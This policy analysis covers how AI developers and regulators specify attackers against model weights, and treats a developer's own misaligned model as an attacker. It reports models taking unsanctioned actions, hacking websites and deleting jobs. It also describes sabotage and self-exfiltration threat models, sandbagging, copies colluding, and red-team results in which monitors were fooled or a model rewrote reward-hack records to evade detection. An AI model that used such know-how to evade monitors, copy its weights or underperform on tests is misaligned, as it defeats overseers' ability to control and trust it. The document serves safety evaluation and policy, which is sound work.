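| Developer | Capability threshold | Attackers | Security for the weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Recommendation; Anthropic plans at least ASL-3 and expects to meet it |
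| Anthropic | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced, well-staffed teams | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation; Anthropic plans at least ASL-3 |
| Anthropic | Automated research in key fields | Teams backed by top-tier states; insiders up to the chief executive | Roughly SL4, plus internal controls | Recommendation; Anthropic plans security research and comprehensive internal logging |
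| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | SL2+ | Recommended minimum for the industry |
| Google DeepMind | Accelerated AI research | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders (RAND) | SL3 | Recommended minimum for the industry |
| Google DeepMind | Automated AI research | Standard operations by leading states (RAND) | SL4 | Recommended minimum for the industry |
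| OpenAI, version 2 | High in any tracked category | None specified for theft | OpenAI's High standard | Company requirement |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical in any tracked category | None specified for theft | No standard yet | Halt development until a standard exists |
| NAVER and Nvidia | Varies | No misuser described, according to Zhang | Outside Zhang's survey | Not applicable |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree on SL4 for automated AI research, though neither promises to reach it unilaterally. They differ over dangerous biology, where Google DeepMind has one critical threshold for weapons, at SL2+, while Anthropic separates known weapons from novel ones and recommends SL4 for novel ones. Part of this disagreement may only reflect where they draw their thresholds, because Google DeepMind's covers help for people with low to medium resources and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons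 concerns teams with millions of dollars.

### The EU's Security Goal

Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Of these, the European rules do the most to make companies specify an attacker.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act does not define "adequate", but a company can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that it complies. Companies that do not sign the voluntary code must show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, while Meta refused.

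In the code's Safety and Security chapter, Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, which specifies the threat actors its security should protect against. These must include non-state external threats, insider threats and any other threat actors the signatory expects. In setting the goal, the signatory must also consider its models' current and expected capabilities. The code therefore includes the matching rule, but each signatory decides how strong an attacker to assume at each stage.

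The code requires the goal to cover insiders, so a goal that covered only outside criminals would fall short. The goal must cover states only if the company expects them to attack, although a leading developer would struggle to argue that it does not. The code does not specify which insiders the goal must cover, so a company could include ordinary employees but exclude people with access to the weights, as Anthropic did for ASL-3, and argue that it had addressed insider threats. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Office would accept this.

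After setting its goal, a signatory must implement security measures that meet it. These include the measures in an appendix to the code, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The signatory may introduce them in stages as a model becomes more capable. In the appendix, insider threats include theft or sabotage by the models themselves. A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

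For each model, the signatory must also report to the AI Office what its Security Goal is, how its measures meet that goal, and how far those measures align with international standards or other guidance. The code cites RAND's study as an example of such guidance but does not require any RAND level. By contrast, METR's sample policy, the *Safety Security Framework*, calls for security that meets at least RAND's SL3 goals.

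The EU makes companies specify an attacker to a regulator, but outsiders may not see this Security Goal. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove details that would weaken their security. The AI Office can still compare the companies' goals and question one that seems too weak. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can impose them from August 2026.

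### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

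That phrase covers every possible thief but does not require the developer to choose which ones to defend against. A company could apparently comply by describing its access controls and audits without saying whether it expects them to stop a state. Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

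SB 53 can still make an attacker specification legally important, because a company must comply with whatever it publishes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but notes that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer is managing catastrophic risk.

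These penalties give companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promises to stop OC4 operations breaks its framework if it lacks the necessary defences, but a breach is much harder to prove if the promise is only of "appropriate" security. Companies can also keep their more ambitious statements out of the legal document. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond or differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which in any case presents SL4 as a recommendation. A Californian prosecutor would therefore struggle to treat a failure to reach SL4 as a violation.

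California's incident-reporting rules also have a gap. Under their theft provision, stealing a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the provision would not cover a government that quietly copied the weights and used them for research. The EU code is stricter. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of them.

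New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to specifying an attacker. It required developers to describe reasonable protections against unauthorised access that could lead to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". It did not define "sophisticated", but the phrase would have made it hard for a developer to prepare only for amateurs. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law close to California's, so large developers will publish a framework that describes how they protect their weights.

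### The lack of a US federal standard

No federal law appears to require a US developer to protect its model weights against a particular class of attacker, though individual government contracts might. Federal criminal law punishes people who steal trade secrets or break into computers, but it does not specify how strong the victim's defences must be.

The Commerce Department came close to a federal rule in January 2025 with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights and set security conditions for some data centres abroad, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it and not enforce it.

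*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would go much further. National security and health agencies, the standards institute NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, based on how the government already classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The agencies would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

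The proposal's complaint that companies decide for themselves "how much protection is enough" is a political argument that understates what the European and state laws already require, but it is largely accurate about the choice of attacker. The EU code requires a company to report its choice to a regulator, and California requires it to publish its practices, but neither sets a minimum strength for the attacker a company must assume at a given level of model capability. Under the proposal, the government would set the safeguards itself. It would then have to settle questions on which Anthropic and Google DeepMind disagree, such as whether a model that helps to design new pathogens needs protection from states or only from the people most likely to use it.

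## The AI model as the assumed attacker

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has a threshold for planning against the developer's own model. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage, deliberately or not, that would irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where models may have the chance to tamper with their successors' training and with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

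A developer whose model reaches the threshold should be able to make a strong case that the model will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic thinks a fairly simple argument about what the model cannot do may be enough at first. Later, the developer will probably need some combination of limits on the model's access, monitoring, tests showing that the model cannot commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

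A developer has some advantages over this attacker that it lacks against a foreign intelligence service. The developer decides what the model may access, can run the model thousands of times, and can read the reasoning the model writes before acting. The developer still has to specify the attacker, because no test reproduces all the information a model might have or all the actions it might take in months of real work.

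### What to specify about a model

The fields from the first section need some changes when the attacker is a model. Money and staff matter less, while the model's skill at acting unnoticed and the relationship between its copies matter more. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, covers all the necessary fields but spreads them across nearly 60 pages. The table collects them.

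| Field | What to specify | Anthropic's answer for Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The harmful goal, and the situations in which the model pursues it | Any of six harmful outcomes, intended or not; honest mistakes do not count |
| Skill at acting unnoticed | How well the model can plan, keep secrets and choose its moment | Low, but somewhat higher than in earlier models |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | What the model knows about how the company watches it | Little, with no feedback to learn from |
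| Access | The systems, data and permissions available to it | Broad access to research, code and computing power, but no permission to manage access controls |
| Number of attempts | How often it could try, and what happens after a detection | Probably more than one attempt, if it made any |
| Coordination | Whether copies can share a plan | Limited, because a complex plan would probably leave readable traces |
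| Failure of the defence | The event that the safeguards must prevent | One of the six outcomes, some of which the company could reverse if it noticed quickly |

The six outcomes are persistently poor work on safety research, targeted interference with that research, hidden weaknesses in code, tampering with the training data of future models, copying weights to an outside computer, and running an unsupervised copy inside the company. None is a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic chose these intermediate events because it expects most of the risk to pass through one of them or something similar, and because hidden weaknesses in code, for example, are much easier to test for than a catastrophe years later.

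Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of harmful aim a model might have, which it calls coherent and context-dependent misalignment. A coherently misaligned model has a broadly consistent harmful goal that affects most of what it does. A model with context-dependent misalignment has such a goal only in certain situations and may be harmless in all others. The coherent kind is more dangerous because the model can take more opportunities and combine many small actions, but testers also have more chances to find it. To test its methods, Anthropic trained a model to introduce flaws into code only under particular conditions. Its audit missed the problem, unlike the audits in three earlier exercises, but its monitoring of the model's actions caught it. A specification that describes only a coherent attacker would leave out the kind that audits are more likely to miss.

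Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview may be able to do every task that the six outcomes require if it has enough computing power, nobody monitors it, and it can fail and try again. The company therefore relies on a narrow assumption about skill, that the model cannot do these tasks covertly and reliably. It divides this assumption into three parts: the model cannot work through a complex plan without revealing it in its written reasoning, cannot reliably keep a secret, and cannot reliably recognise a good opportunity and succeed on the first try.

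The model's knowledge of the safeguards matters just as much. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". It knows of weaknesses that it expects the model not to know about, and Mythos Preview did not name the most important ones when asked to guess them. The defences would be less effective if a person or an earlier model had planted the details in the training data, though Anthropic considers this very unlikely. Anthropic also withholds the details from the public, partly so that future models do not learn them from the internet. A specification that assumes the model does not know these details may therefore become outdated if the developer publishes them.

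The specification should give the assumed attacker the access that models really have, which may be more than the developer intended. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a later assessment, lists a case Anthropic disclosed in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It also describes extending monitoring to most other internal uses of Anthropic's leading models as agents, which the Mythos Preview assessment had covered less fully.

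### How many attempts, and how many copies

Anthropic argues that if Mythos Preview tried to cause one of the six outcomes, it would probably try more than once, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it. If the model has *n* good opportunities and takes each one independently with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one attempt is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest when *p* = 1/*n*. That maximum is 44 per cent for three opportunities and falls towards 37 per cent as the number grows. With three or more opportunities, the model is therefore more likely than not to make either no attempts or at least two.

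This calculation does not establish that a model that tries once will probably try again, because it groups repeated attempts with no attempts. With many opportunities and *p* = 1/*n*, the chance of no attempt is about 37 per cent, of exactly one about 37 per cent, and of two or more about 26 per cent. If the model makes any attempt, there is a 58 per cent chance that it makes only one. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the model would act more often than this. At five times the rate, that chance would fall to about 3 per cent. Anthropic has some evidence for the assumption, since Mythos Preview was poor at performing a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Anthropic also doubts that any current model could do so under realistic conditions.

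The specification also has to state how the company responds when it detects an attempt. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden second task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of the runs in which it wrote long reasoning. Earlier models succeeded in almost none. At that 3.8 per cent rate, a model that made 20 independent attempts would have about a 54 per cent chance of at least one unnoticed success if the company never reacted. If the monitor noticed every unsuccessful attempt and the company withdrew the model after the first detection, the chance would stay at 3.8 per cent. The company's response can therefore matter more than the monitor's accuracy. Anthropic has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models, though it expects them to catch blatant cases.

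Copies of one model could also work together. Anthropic expects a misaligned copy to have difficulty spreading a complex plan, because its channels to other copies mostly carry text that monitors or employees read. If the plan reached hundreds of copies over several days, someone would probably see it. This argument is reasonable for slow, elaborate schemes, but it applies less to copies that act alike without communicating, which they might do because they have the same weights. Anthropic also argues that context-dependent misalignment would be hard to spread, but this matters little if the misalignment is coherent, since every copy would already have it.

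### Why affordances are a claim about the model

When testers decide what a red team may know and do, they make assumptions about the model it represents. They assume that the model could study the monitor's past decisions if they let the red team do so, and that it would have no chance to learn from failure if they allow the red team only one attempt. A successful defence supports conclusions about the real model only if the model has no important advantage that the red team lacked.

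A human red team can have an advantage over the model it stands in for, because its planning may not be monitored. In its June progress report, METR (2026) says that one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a model, to test the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Anthropic's monitors can read much of a model's written reasoning, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat them.

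This conclusion follows only if a model needs to write its plans where a monitor can read them. If a future model could plan equally well without doing so, the researcher's success would be a much better guide to what the model could achieve.

In another test, Anthropic varied the number of attempts and the feedback the model received. It gave Mythos Preview records of reward hacking (getting a good score in training without properly doing the task) and asked it to rewrite them so that a monitor would be less likely to notice the hacking. With one attempt, the model reduced detection rates by 1 to 60 per cent, but every type of hack still triggered a severe warning. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it stopped about 40 per cent of the hacks from triggering that warning.

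Anthropic considers the second set of affordances unrealistic because it does not train its models against this monitor, so they get no such feedback. This is a good reason to give the first result more weight, if training works as intended. In the same assessment, however, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the scoring code access to the model's private reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The error did not give the model feedback from the monitor, but it shows that a mistake can make an assumption about training false.

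Failures also depend on what a model's setup allows it to do. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. But the model had internet access and lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to generally released models.

### A correction about one component

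Anthropic published the Mythos Preview assessment on 7 April 2026 and corrected it three days later. One correction concerned the rewriting test and a related test on known reward hacks. In the related test, the monitoring had detected about 90 per cent of the hacks often enough to rate them as severe. Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of the system that monitors training.

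The correction changed what the figures measured, but not the figures themselves. The whole system might perform better than the component, because another part could catch what the component misses. It might also perform worse, if a later stage discards a correct warning. In an invented example, if the first stage flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and the second passes 80 per cent of those warnings to a person, the person is warned about only 72 per cent of harmful actions. An attacker who could influence the second stage might reduce that share without affecting the first stage's score.

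Anthropic uses a separate system to monitor internal use of its models. The system's second stage selects cases for researchers to review. In a simple test, Anthropic inserted five records from a red-teaming exercise into a day of ordinary use, and the second stage selected four of them for review. With only five records, this result is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. Anthropic did not test the whole process against records designed to defeat it. The system also found several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview had taken in real use. This is better evidence of the system's practical value, though those actions were seldom covert.

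A control evaluation should state the red team's affordances and which part of the defence it covers. Otherwise readers may apply a result for one component to the whole company.

### Three ways to set the red team's skill

Testers also have to decide how skilled the red team should be. They could use the strongest red team available, usually experts with plenty of time. They could match the model's measured ability, for example by having the model itself play the attacker. Or they could make the red team more skilled than the model by some margin.

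In what is apparently the same METR exercise, Anthropic's monitor could accurately be described as nearly useless or very good, depending on the red team. The best strategy devised by a human had a detection rate of about zero against the monitor Anthropic was using by the time of the assessment. Of ten strategies that took a human medium effort, seven or eight largely failed to get past that monitor. When a model generated the attacks, with varying amounts of information about the best human strategy, the monitor scored 14 out of 15.

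If a defence holds against the strongest attack the testers can mount, it will probably hold against any weaker attacker with the same affordances or fewer. The result can therefore remain useful after the developer releases a better model. But the testers' strongest attack may be far weaker than the strongest possible one. In METR's exercise, one person worked for three weeks, while a model in daily use might have thousands of copies working for months. If the defence fails, the test proves that a weakness exists, but not that the current model could find or use it.

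An evaluation that gives the assumed attacker the model's measured ability tests whether the current model could defeat the current safeguards. If the safeguards fail, the problem is urgent because only the model's good behaviour is preventing harm. If they hold, the result is reassuring only if the measurement is accurate. The model might have recognised the test and deliberately performed badly (sandbagging), or the testers might not have found the instructions that bring out its full ability. The result also stops applying when the company releases a more capable model or gives the existing one better tools.

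A margin can allow for measurement error and some improvement in the model, but testers have to decide how large to make it. Doubling the measured rate adds little or nothing if the rate is about zero, as it was on SHADE-Arena before Mythos Preview. Anthropic writes that capability increased more between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview than between previous releases, so a margin based on past progress would also have been too small.

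The margin is probably clearer if testers express it as specific advantages, such as extra attempts, knowledge of one safeguard, or the ability to plan without writing anything down. Anthropic's test came close to this by adding information from the best human strategy to the model's existing skill. If the defence fails against a specific advantage, testers can see which one was responsible and watch for signs that the next model has it. Unless testers also combine these advantages, the results provide little evidence about an attacker that has several at once.

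### What Anthropic's risk assessments assume

Anthropic (2025) first piloted these assessments on Claude Opus 4, to try out the kind of evidence it expected to need for more capable models. The later assessments in the table all rely to some extent on models being unable to act covertly, but they differ in the access they consider and in what else they assume the model cannot do. The first row combines Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* with the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), because both focus on Claude Opus 4.6 and make the same four claims about it. The last row describes the August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026).

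| Assessment | What it grants the model | What it assumes the model cannot do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (sabotage report and February report) | Heavy use inside Anthropic, with and without human operators, and wide use outside, including by governments and other AI developers | Hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's assessment; reason in secret well enough, or carry out complex long-term plans well enough, to cause serious harm despite the safeguards | Experience with earlier models, audits, tests of covert skill, and limited reliability on long software tasks |
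| Claude Mythos Preview (April update) | Broad use inside Anthropic as an autonomous agent; perhaps every skill the harmful tasks need | Do those tasks covertly and reliably, without trial and error | Tests of hidden reasoning, secret keeping and timing, audits, and monitoring of real use |
| Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" (August report) | Internal and external use | Act covertly with much skill | Tests of covert skill, experience with earlier models, deliberately misaligned training experiments, and audits |

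For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied partly on general limits to the model's ability. It described the model as capable, but not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. By April, it described Mythos Preview the same way for tasks that would take hours or days, and it no longer relied on general limits. The specification was now more demanding in this respect, because it assumed an attacker with nearly all the relevant skills except secrecy and reliability.

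Anthropic also narrowed the specification by excluding honest mistakes from the Mythos Preview assessment. The Opus 4.6 assessments had counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm. The Mythos Preview assessment still included unintended harm from misaligned actions, such as a model bypassing a security rule to finish a task and leaving a permanent weakness. According to Mowshowitz, the August report keeps the exclusion. He objects that recent failures at OpenAI involved mostly incidental harm. His objection matters for defence because a monitor designed to find a scheming model might overlook a careless one that does the same damage. Anthropic's monitoring flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it emphasised the most dangerous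 outcomes.

Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.5 widely, including for important work, and had seen no serious signs of a coherent harmful goal. Because Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability, Anthropic thought it very unlikely to have such a goal. Anthropic recognised that this argument from earlier models cannot cover all its future models, and gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because of the larger jump in ability. The argument also assumes that the earlier models could not have hidden a harmful goal. If they could have, confidence in each new model would rest on unjustified confidence in the previous one.

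The tests of covert skill are more direct, but Anthropic lists three important limitations for Mythos Preview. None of the tests reproduces the harmful tasks. In several, the model's instructions contain the secret it must keep, which may be harder to hide than a goal acquired in training, so the tests could underestimate its ability. Anthropic also did not train the model specifically for most of the tests, so it could not rule out sandbagging. It tried to improve the SHADE-Arena results with better instructions and with a version of the model that refuses fewer requests, but neither significantly increased how often the model succeeded unnoticed.

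On two other tests, Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic found this surprising but thought deliberate underperformance unlikely, mainly because the model would have needed to plan such a precise strategy without revealing it in its reasoning. This argument is partly circular, since the model's ability to hide its reasoning is part of what is in question. However, Anthropic also found that replacing the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not reduce its performance, which suggests that it was not hiding useful information in the wording. A model has less obvious reason to underperform on a mathematics problem than on a test of secrecy.

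The first of the August report's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In the report's limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that this claim could be wrong, that abilities could change suddenly as models grow, and that models could be more aware of tests than it believes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also accepts that many of the other claims would fail if the first were false. He thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise.

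The claims also show that Anthropic has least confidence in its safeguards against a model with unknown misalignment across a wide range of situations. It considers catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment likely to be mitigated, but harm from such a model only "somewhat likely" to be. The overall argument therefore depends heavily on such a model being very unlikely to exist. Mowshowitz rejects even the weaker claim, reasoning that if Anthropic had failed to detect such misalignment, it would probably not have mitigated it. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, citing an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review.

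These are one company's descriptions of its own models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It focuses on rogue deployments, in which a model runs without the company's permission or oversight, so the assumed attacker has a narrower aim than in Anthropic's assessments. The monitoring of models' written reasoning that OpenAI plans to expand, described in the previous section, also works best against a model that cannot plan without writing out its reasoning.

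### The model as a kind of insider

A model that works inside a company resembles an insider, and several specifications classify it as one. The SL5 Standard treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider, and the EU's code of practice counts theft and sabotage by models among insider threats. Anthropic plans to search its internal development logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

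Comparing the model to an insider is useful because companies already know how to limit what insiders can do. They can restrict access to what a job requires, ask a second person to approve sensitive actions, and keep records. A company that makes this comparison is also less likely to assume that its outer defences are relevant, since a model, like an employee, starts inside them.

But a company cannot estimate the risk from copies of a model as it would for employees. In Nevo's example, 50 employees with an independent 2 per cent chance each of stealing the weights gave a 64 per cent chance of at least one thief. If a company instead runs 50 copies of a model that has a 2 per cent chance of being coherently misaligned, the chance of at least one misaligned copy is only 2 per cent, but in that case all 50 copies would be misaligned together. Requiring a second copy to approve the first one's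 work would then add little protection, whereas a second employee would usually add a lot. Context-dependent misalignment is closer to the human case, because one copy may meet the conditions that trigger it while the others do not.

Deterrence also works differently for models than for people. Holden Karnofsky doubted that a cloud company would steal Claude's weights partly because he thought executives would be unwilling to approve it. Employees can also go to prison for theft. A developer has no comparable reason to expect a model to fear punishment, although a model might avoid acting if it expected the company to catch and retrain it.

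Calling a model an insider can also make it unclear which attackers a security standard covers. In the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic repeats that ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders and discloses that Mythos Preview occasionally receives relatively sensitive internal access. If a model can be an insider and that access extends to systems that process the weights, ASL-3 is not meant to stop the model from stealing its own weights. Anthropic does not resolve this question, but it considers its security measures and other safeguards together only a weak reason to expect that the model would not copy itself out. It relies more on the model's apparent lack of any tendency to try.

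### When the model can influence the evidence

Human insiders might tamper with the records of their own actions, but an AI model may also help produce the developer's evidence about whether the model is safe. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the training environments for Opus 4.6 on whether they encouraged a model to seek power, and gave none of them more than 18 out of 100. Opus 4.6 monitored Mythos Preview. The August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment.

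Anthropic considered whether models might cooperate to hide misalignment and thought it unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading records from important tests of Mythos Preview, and chose a substantial minority of the records at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important problems that models had missed and no signs of deliberate tampering. Anthropic also tested whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behaviour by a copy of itself. It saw nothing concerning, but describes these tests as small and probably not very realistic. The manual review is stronger evidence, although a person might miss the same subtle problem that a model missed.

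In its policy, Anthropic expects this problem to grow, because models that can automate AI research may do much of the work behind risk assessments and may also be very good at deception. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models apply very high standards of evidence and carefully analyse the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems have manipulated it. An attacker specification for such a model should therefore list the evidence that the model could have altered, including test results, monitoring records and the code that analyses them. A test showing that the model is poor at deception would be weak evidence if the model could have influenced the result.

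Outside reviewers can help if they see more than the developer's conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning, but reviewers would need the original records to discover that a model had falsified the underlying data. Anthropic keeps these records for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and for most evaluations, but notes that they support later investigation only if nobody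 has tampered with them.

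## How conservative the assumptions should be

Developers have limited evidence about what their attackers can do, whether the attacker is a foreign state or a model that may have underperformed in its tests. To allow for this, a conservative developer assumes the attacker is at least as capable as it probably is. People disagree about how much extra ability to assume, and about whether a company that assumes a very strong attacker should also promise to stop it.

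### Why the evidence may understate attackers

One of several reasons RAND gives for a margin is that states can carry out many operations in secret. It cites a newspaper report, based on secret documents, that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Secrecy shows that estimates based on known attacks are too low, but it doesn't show by how much. With no public cases, there could have been no hidden operations against AI companies last year, or twenty, so someone who relied on secrecy alone could justify almost any amount of spending.

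Another reason is that states can reuse their attack tools cheaply. But RAND adds that each use of a valuable software flaw risks exposing it, which could make it useless for other operations. So a state has a reason to save its best tools for the most valuable targets. This supports increasing the safety margin with the model's capability over assuming the worst for every model.

RAND also assumes that attackers have methods unknown to security experts, and gives examples of states that developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. Since a company cannot design a specific countermeasure to a method it doesn't know about, it can add independent layers of defence so that one unknown method does not give the attacker everything.

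Finally, underestimating attackers is usually harder to correct than overestimating them. A company can relax controls that prove excessive, having wasted only money and time, but if its security is too weak, it may lose control of the weights for good. RAND expects some of the strongest measures to take years, so a company that waits for proof that a state wants its models would start them too late. Overestimating attackers can also do lasting harm, though, because a company that slows its research may lose a lead that it never regains.

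### What strong assumptions cost

RAND writes that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the lower levels. Its experts disagreed sharply about one of these compromises, limiting the output of systems that hold the weights. Some considered the limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmed legitimate work.

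Anthropic built limits of this kind for ASL-3. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls them "a pretty good bet" but worries that Anthropic's focus on them and on the weights took effort away from "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack.

Karnofsky led the February 2026 rewrite that turned SL4 into a recommendation, and he defends that change in the essay. He is not neutral on the subject. According to the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company.

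Karnofsky's main objection to the old policy is that Anthropic could not have complied with it. He says that people generally took it to require protection against state-backed programmes once models reached the next thresholds, and that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of models reaching them within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

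He describes two kinds of damage from this, the first of which was to planning. Staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3, but the goals for the next level were so daunting that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He concludes that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable, and compares this to running faster when aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

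The damage to risk assessment is more worrying. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its own policy would have required a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but a policy that assumes a very strong attacker and attaches a severe consequence to that assumption gives staff a reason to underestimate the model.

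Williams and Freund, at the research organisation GovAI, consider three options Anthropic had. It could keep the commitment and pause, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and use an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors had not adopted similar ones, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise that a company will not keep.

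They also see losses. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies release anyway would not get the same reaction. Other companies may also cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return.

The argument from honesty is a good reason not to promise protection against states, but not a reason to assume that they won't attack. A company can acknowledge that a state could probably steal its weights and still decide to continue. Anthropic seems to have done roughly this. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company accepts that neither it nor any other leading developer can currently withstand such attackers.

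### Disagreeing about the attacker or about the harm

Two people who hold the same view of the attacker can still disagree about a defence if they expect different losses from a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence costs $2 billion and cuts a state's chance of success from 80 to 20 per cent. If *q* is the chance that the state makes an attempt and *L* is the loss from a theft in billions of dollars, the defence prevents an average loss of 0.6*qL*. It pays for itself if *q* is greater than 2/(0.6*L*), which is about 33 per cent for a loss of $10 billion and about 3 per cent for a loss of $100 billion.

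| Person | Chance of an attempt | Loss from a theft | Average loss prevented | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | $10 billion | $0.6 billion | No |
| Ben | 10% | $100 billion | $6 billion | Yes |
| Carla | 50% | $10 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| Dev | 2% | $100 billion | $1.2 billion | No |

Ana and Ben agree about the attacker, so they need to discuss what a thief could do with the model, not how skilled foreign hackers are. Ana and Carla agree about the harm, so they should look for better evidence about the attacker. Ben and Carla both want the defence, but Carla would change her mind long before Ben if new evidence showed that attempts were rare.

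Some real disputes resemble the one between Ana and Ben. Google DeepMind recommends only SL2+ for models that help with cyberattacks because it expects defenders to limit the damage, so someone who wants SL4 for the same model may still agree with it about state attackers.

People may also disagree about how well the defence works and what it costs. If it cut the state's chance of success only from 80 to 70 per cent, it would never be worth its cost with a $10 billion loss, and with a $100 billion loss it would be worth it only if an attempt were more than 20 per cent likely. If the defence worked as first assumed but also delayed research at a cost of $8 billion, the threshold for the larger loss would rise from about 3 to 17 per cent, which is why the disagreement among RAND's experts about productivity is so important.

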